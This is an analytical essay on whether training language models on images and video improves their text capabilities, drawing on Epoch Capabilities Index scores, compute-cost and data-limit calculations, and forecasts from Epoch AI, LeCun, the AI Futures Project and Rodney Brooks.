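The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmark scores into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The table uses the ECI values Epoch AI published with its 1 September 2026 data. The third column is based on the developers' and hosts' model pages where those pages are clear. The entries for Kimi K2.6 and K3 are based on the assumption that the Chinese company Moonshot kept the image training it introduced with K2.5, and the entry for DeepSeek's August update on the assumption that the model remained text-only.

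| Model | Released in 2026 | Trained on | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January | Text and images | 148.2 | 146.7 to 149.4 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February | Text | 146.2 | 144.5 to 147.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April | Text | 150.9 | 149.3 to 152.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | Text and images | 151.0 | 149.4 to 152.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April | Text | 149.2 | 147.5 to 151.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Text | 152.0 | 150.2 to 154.0 |
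| Inkling | 15 July | Text, images, audio and video | 148.7 | 145.8 to 150.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Text and images | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, updated | 13 August | Text | 155.2 | 153.5 to 157.2 |

Xiaomi's MiMo family includes both text-only models, such as MiMo-V2-Flash, and models that take images, such as MiMo-VL. None of them appears in Epoch AI's table.

The three April releases make the best comparison because they came out within 17 days of each other and each uses very roughly 30 to 50 billion parameters per token. Kimi K2.6, the multimodal one, scored 0.1 points above GLM-5.1 and 1.8 above DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but all three intervals overlap. By summer the best multimodal model was ahead. DeepSeek's August model would need another eight weeks to match Kimi K3 at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, which puts it about three months behind. But Inkling,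 which had the widest range of training data, scored lowest of the summer releases.

None of this isolates the effect of images. The developers also differ in compute, model size, text data and how much reinforcement learning they did. Two models with the same index score may have been tested on different benchmarks, because the index doesn't require a result on every one. A developer with more money can afford both a better language model and a vision team, which would make image training look useful even if it didn't improve the model's language ability.

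Comparing models from the same company removes some of these problems. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training the base of its text-only K2 model on a large mixture of text and images. K2.5 scored 2.1 points more than K2 Thinking, a text-only model released 82 days earlier. Frontier scores rise by about 3.1 points in that time, so adding images brought no visible gain beyond the usual trend.

Z.ai's report *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) compares a vision model with GLM-5-Turbo, its text-only base, on three sets of coding tasks posed in text. It also gives scores for Kimi K2.5.

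| Coding tasks | GLM-5-Turbo (text) | GLM-5V-Turbo (images added) | Kimi K2.5 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-end | 20.5 | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Front-end | 69.4 | 68.4 | 62.3 |
| Exploring a code repository | 68.9 | 72.2 | 66.7 |

According to the report's introduction, the vision model beats its base on all three, but it scored one point lower on front-end work. Adding vision clearly did no great harm to coding. The two gains are harder to credit to the images, because the vision model also got extra training on code, including examples that pair pictures with the code that draws them. The reinforcement learning stage, which covered more than 30 kinds of task, accounted for only 0.2 of the 2.3 points gained on back-end work.

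Evidence from released models is mixed on spatial puzzles, where images have the best chance of helping. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model of the same size, on the same puzzles written as text. Both solved about 35% of the easiest puzzles and almost none of the hardest. The vision-language model solved only about 12% of the easiest when it had to read them from pictures. Because most of the scores were so low, a modest lead like the one images gave the largest model in *More Than Seeing* could easily have gone unnoticed.

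*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) provides some evidence that multimodal models use what they learned from images when they reason about text. In two models that also generate pictures, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, researchers found a single direction in the internal numbers that carried spatial structure. Deleting it selectively disrupted reasoning that depends on spatial imagery. This shows that the models rely on that structure, but not that they solve more problems than a text-only model would, since a text-only model may solve the same problems in another way.

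### What sped progress up

Progress on the ECI has been much faster since about 2024. If training on images had caused this, forecasters would have good reason to expect further gains from training on video.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two connected straight lines to the best score at each date. The fit was best when the lines met in April 2024, with the rate rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later tried eight kinds of curve on four measures. For three of the measures, the best fit was one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for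 the rest.

Epoch AI does not claim to know exactly which change caused the acceleration. Companies began to use more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and longer written reasoning within a few months of each other. The three measures on which progress sped up also focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI does not name training on images or video as a cause in either of its reports.

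The reasoning explanation doesn't fit the dates perfectly. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September 2024, after the end of the 90% interval for the April 2024 break (March 2023 to August 2024). The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises a similar objection about METR's time horizons. It dates the faster trend to February or March 2024 and points out that several models without built-in reasoning were already on it. Going by dates alone, image training could also explain the break, since Google released Gemini in December 2023 and Claude first accepted images in March 2024.

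But two cases in the index suggest that reasoning training, rather than image input, explains the faster progress. The leading models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, took images as well as text but improved by only 6 points a year. DeepSeek-R1, which added reasoning training to the text-only V3 base, scored 6.6 points more than V3 had 25 days earlier. That gain equals nearly six months of progress at the faster rate.

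Text-only model families have also kept improving at a good pace since then. Z.ai's models gained about 15 points a year from GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and DeepSeek's gained about 10 a year between R1 and August 2026. So most of the recent progress probably didn't depend on multimodal training, and forecasters who want to know whether that progress will last should look at reinforcement learning instead. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, does this and predicts that METR's horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up too large a share of compute for companies to keep scaling it up so quickly.

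### A delay of about five weeks

For a developer with plenty of text, images have a price. In the mixture with the most multimodal data that Wu and colleagues tested, matching the loss of a text-only model took 16.9% more compute. If the compute available for training grows fivefold each year, the developer has to wait

$$\frac{\ln 1.169}{\ln 5} = 0.097 \text{ years}$$

or about five weeks. The two lighter mixtures would cost ten days and three weeks.

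At 14 ECI points a year, five weeks corresponds to 1.4 points. The intervals in the table of open-weight models are about three to five points wide, so a loss or gain of this size would be too small to detect there.

This one-off delay is shorter if other factors speed up progress. If better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the delay falls from five weeks to three. Globaia, summarising a METR assessment from November 2026, says progress at Anthropic has recently been about twice as fast as before. Doubling the pace would cut the five-week delay to two and a half weeks.

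The calculation assumes that a rule fitted to models with up to 3 billion active parameters still holds for the largest commercial training runs, which use at least 10,000 times as much compute. It also assumes that the developer chooses the best model size for the new mixture. Wu and colleagues warn that a developer who keeps the old size may not recover the loss at all. But their multimodal models kept up with text-only models on text benchmarks when both were trained on the same amount of text, so the only drawback is the extra compute.

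The answer changes when text runs short. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best number of tokens grows with the square root of compute. If images multiply the usable data by m, the date when data becomes the constraint moves back by

$$\frac{2\ln m}{\ln 5}$$

years. The result depends almost entirely on how much text a picture can replace.

| Assumption about images and video | Usable data | Data limit moves back by |
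|---|---|---|
| Ten of Epoch AI's text-equivalent tokens replace one text token | 1.09 times | 5 weeks |
| One replaces one | 1.88 times | 9 months |
| Epoch AI's more optimistic figure of 2024 | 3 times | 16 months |
| Epoch AI's figure of 2025 | 10 times | 2.9 years |

In the first row, the gain is no larger than the five-week delay. The actual net effect would be worse, because a developer who used all of that visual data would train on nearly nine visual tokens for every ten text tokens, about three times the share in Wu and colleagues' heaviest mixture. In the last row, the gain is about thirty times the delay, so a forecaster who ignored images would put the slowdown years too early.

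The delay comes now, though, while the benefit comes only after text runs out. By then, repeated text, synthetic text and reinforcement learning may have provided the same benefit more cheaply. The experiments so far suggest that the first row of the table is closer to the truth than the last, at least for skills that people exercise in words.

### LeCun: text will not get there

Yann LeCun is the most pessimistic about text. He said in a Paris talk in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to intelligence like ours, as reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he grants that they do well at coding and mathematics, but points out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can without training. He adds that no one has a "level five" car, one that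 can drive itself anywhere a person could, although a teenager learns to drive in hours.

Driving and robotics are good tests of whether AI understands the physical world, but they reveal little about whether text is the problem. Companies have trained driving systems and robots on enormous amounts of video, and they still fall short. This is evidence against current methods of training on images at least as much as against training on text.

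LeCun's claim could therefore fail in two ways. If a token-predicting model trained on text and video drove a level-five self-driving car, he would be wrong about the method but could still be right that text alone was not enough. If a text-only model did original work across many sciences, he would be wrong about text, regardless of progress on self-driving. Such work would also count against his description of a language model, in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, as a system with a giant memory that does not invent new solutions. Text-only models' Olympiad proofs already fit poorly with that description. He attaches no date to his general claim, so slow progress cannot refute it.

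### Epoch AI: data can stretch

Epoch AI expects data shortages to be manageable through 2030, because developers can add other kinds of data or get more out of the text they have. Training larger models on the same text could by itself extend scaling by 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth, if Epoch AI's researchers are right in estimating a hundredfold gain.

Epoch AI's trend line for the index reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a new leading model. A score below that range would not be enough to show that data was the cause, since a pause in training or a shortage of chips would have the same effect. The soft-constraint view would be hard to defend if training sets stopped growing and the index fell below the trend line even though compute kept growing.

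### The AI Futures Project: modality hardly matters

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecasting model in December 2025 that has no separate input for images or video. The model uses compute, labour and the quality of research judgment to estimate when AI could take over the programming at an AI company, and how much that would then speed up research. Leaving out modality makes sense if software and AI research are mostly done in text and automated researchers could then work on vision and robots.

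The evidence on text tasks gives no strong reason to add learning from images or physical experience to the forecasting model as a separate input. The forecasters would have been wrong to omit it if AI systems could handle months-long software projects but research still failed to speed up because the systems lacked something that only images or physical experience could teach. A failure caused by scarce compute or poor judgment would not show that the omission was wrong, because the forecasting model already allows for both.

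### Those who expect robots to lag

Others expect AI to become capable of office work first and physical work much later. Some point to METR's finding that models had much shorter time horizons on tasks that involve using a computer screen than on software tasks, but the OSWorld 2.0 results suggest that this gap has since narrowed a lot. The case for a long delay is stronger for work that requires dexterity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, argued in a September 2025 essay that humanoid robots will not learn dexterity by watching videos of people, because people rely on touch and video does not record it. In January 2026, he predicted that deployed robots would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

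If Brooks is right, adding video to a model's training should hardly change forecasts for housework or surgery, even if it helps a lot with recognising objects and planning routes. He disagrees with people who think better video models are the main thing robots need. He would be proved wrong if, before 2036, a robot that learned mainly from video could clear up an unfamiliar kitchen about as fast as a person. If the robot had instead needed millions of hours of recorded touch, only his predicted date would be wrong.
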